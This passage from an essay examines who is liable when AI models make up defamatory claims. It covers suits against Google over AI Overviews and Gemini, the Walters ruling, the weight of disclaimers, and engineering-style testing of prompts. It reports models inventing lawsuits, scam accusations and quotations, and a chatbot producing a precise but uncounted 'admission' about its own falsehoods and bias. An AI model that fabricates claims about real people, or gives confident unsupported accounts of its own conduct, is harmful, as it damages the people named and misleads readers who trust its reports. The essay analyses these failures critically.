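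Wolf River Electric's case looks stronger than Walters's. Its sales staff noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024, and former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. No government had ever sued the company. According to the complaint, none of the pages cited by Google's AI Overview, the summary above the search results, contained the claim. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that the company doesn't appear to be a public figure and seems to have evidence of real losses, which Walters lacked. The rulings reported so far only address which court should hear the case. Google had 30 days to ask for a move to federal court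 after a letter put the damages at $24.7 million, but it took almost three months.

The activist Robby Starbuck must meet a harder standard, because American public figures have to prove actual malice, meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. At a newspaper, a reporter and an editor read a statement before it appears, and lawyers can ask them what they knew. Nobody at Google read the model's statements about Starbuck first. Yet the Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) states that the knowledge must be "brought home" to the people in the organisation responsible for the publication. The model's state of mind, if it has one, is irrelevant, as The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) also noted.

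To show that a person at a company knew about an error, a plaintiff can show that someone there was warned. Starbuck alleges that he complained publicly in December 2023, and that an employee who tried to help him wrote two months later that she had failed and was resigning. He also alleges that Google's lawyers received letters on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The 22 statements he is suing over all came after those letters. If he can prove that responsible people at Google knew and did nothing, they are at fault, and the novelty of the technology hardly matters.

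He also relies on the chatbot's own output, alleging that it admitted to giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and to having a bias that Google had engineered on purpose. Google objected that he could hardly call the model a habitual source of falsehoods and then believe its admissions. The judge let the allegation stand because, at this stage, a Delaware court asks only whether a claim could possibly succeed. A checker should side with Google on this point. The figure is model output about the model's own work, and its precision doesn't show that anyone counted. Google's records would be much better evidence, and if the case continues, Google may have to hand them over, much as a writer hands notes to a fact-checker.

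In the Munich case, the publishers didn't have to prove fault because they wanted an injunction, not damages. Google's overview had answered a search for the company's name and the word "scam" with "Yes", and then described practices of other firms. The first source it listed never mentioned the publishers. They complained by letter and email, Google replied that it couldn't handle complaints sent to that address, and they filled in its online form. A similar text was still appearing eight days after the first complaint. The regional court held in LG München I (2026) that the overview was Google's own statement, since only Google controls the algorithms, and threatened fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Vetrugno (2026) argues in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that the theory of liability was new, though the falsehood was ordinary. Google is contesting the decision, according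 to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026).

The courts in Georgia and Munich treated warnings to readers very differently. OpenAI's terms, as quoted by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), tell users that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy", and such warnings helped the company defeat Walters in Georgia. The legal news service Law360 (2026) reports that Google has made a similar argument to a federal judge in Illinois, saying that ordinary users wouldn't take AI Overviews as fact because of the disclaimers. The Munich judges weren't persuaded. They reasoned that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even though readers could turn to the article inside, and that a summary would lose much of its use if everyone had to open every link to check it.

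Google argued that liability would make AI unworkable in search but gave the court nothing to support this. The judges noted that Google could compare an overview with the pages it came from. They also noted that the websites behind the overview had never made the false claim, so if Google weren't responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to pursue.

That comparison suggests that the developer and the newspaper should each answer for the checks they are in a position to make. A developer whose product cites a page can check automatically, for every user, whether the page mentions the company at all. The developer can't know what a mayor said in a private interview in Quillhaven, but the newspaper can ring her to find out.

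Editors still face legal risk. Fuller (2026), in *Defamation by AI*, warns that even if developers keep winning, claims could surge against people who republish what a model made up. Walters lost partly because the only reader, Riehl, was a sceptical journalist who checked. If Riehl had printed the accusation, thousands of people might have believed it, and a disclaimer on ChatGPT's page would not have warned them.

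### What reviewers gain from a model

The third position comes from engineering. When a service fails, many software teams write a blameless postmortem, an account of what went wrong that assumes everyone involved meant well and acted on what they knew. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, recommends the practice because people who fear punishment hide mistakes, and because teams can fix systems more dependably than they can fix people. On this view, logs, repeatable tests and retraining could do much of what blame does for a human writer.

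This approach works better with models than with reporters. As with the council summaries, an editor can change the instructions and run the model on the same transcripts again. He can also keep everything the model received, whereas a reporter may honestly misremember which document he used.

Comparing sets of instructions is powerful because a model can produce a large sample quickly. Suppose one set of instructions produces an invented quotation in 1% of summaries and another in 0.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, an editor needs roughly 1,000 summaries from each set. A model can write these in an afternoon, and a program can check them against the transcripts. If two reporters had the same error rates and each used 1,000 quotations a year, an editor would need about a year of their work to tell which was more careful.

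If the test finds a fault, the remedy also has a wider effect. A reprimand may improve one reporter, but a developer who retrains a model changes it for everyone who uses it. A newsroom usually can't retrain a commercial model, but it can change the model's instructions, have a program block quotations that don't match a source, or switch to another supplier.

Some limits are practical. Rerunning the model once may not reproduce an error, and the developer may withdraw the version that made it. A model's record on a thousand summaries of council meetings is also weak evidence of how it would handle a murder trial.

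A more basic problem is that someone has to decide to run the tests. Der Spiegel and The New York Times also had the means to check Relotius's and Jayson Blair's sources, but nobody whose job depended on the answer was checking. A newsroom with perfect logs can fail in the same way if no one reads them. The third position therefore needs some of the first or the second. Unless somebody loses something when the model invents a quotation, a busy publisher will have little reason to pay for the thousand runs. A better model next month also doesn't compensate the solar company for the customers it lost in the meantime.
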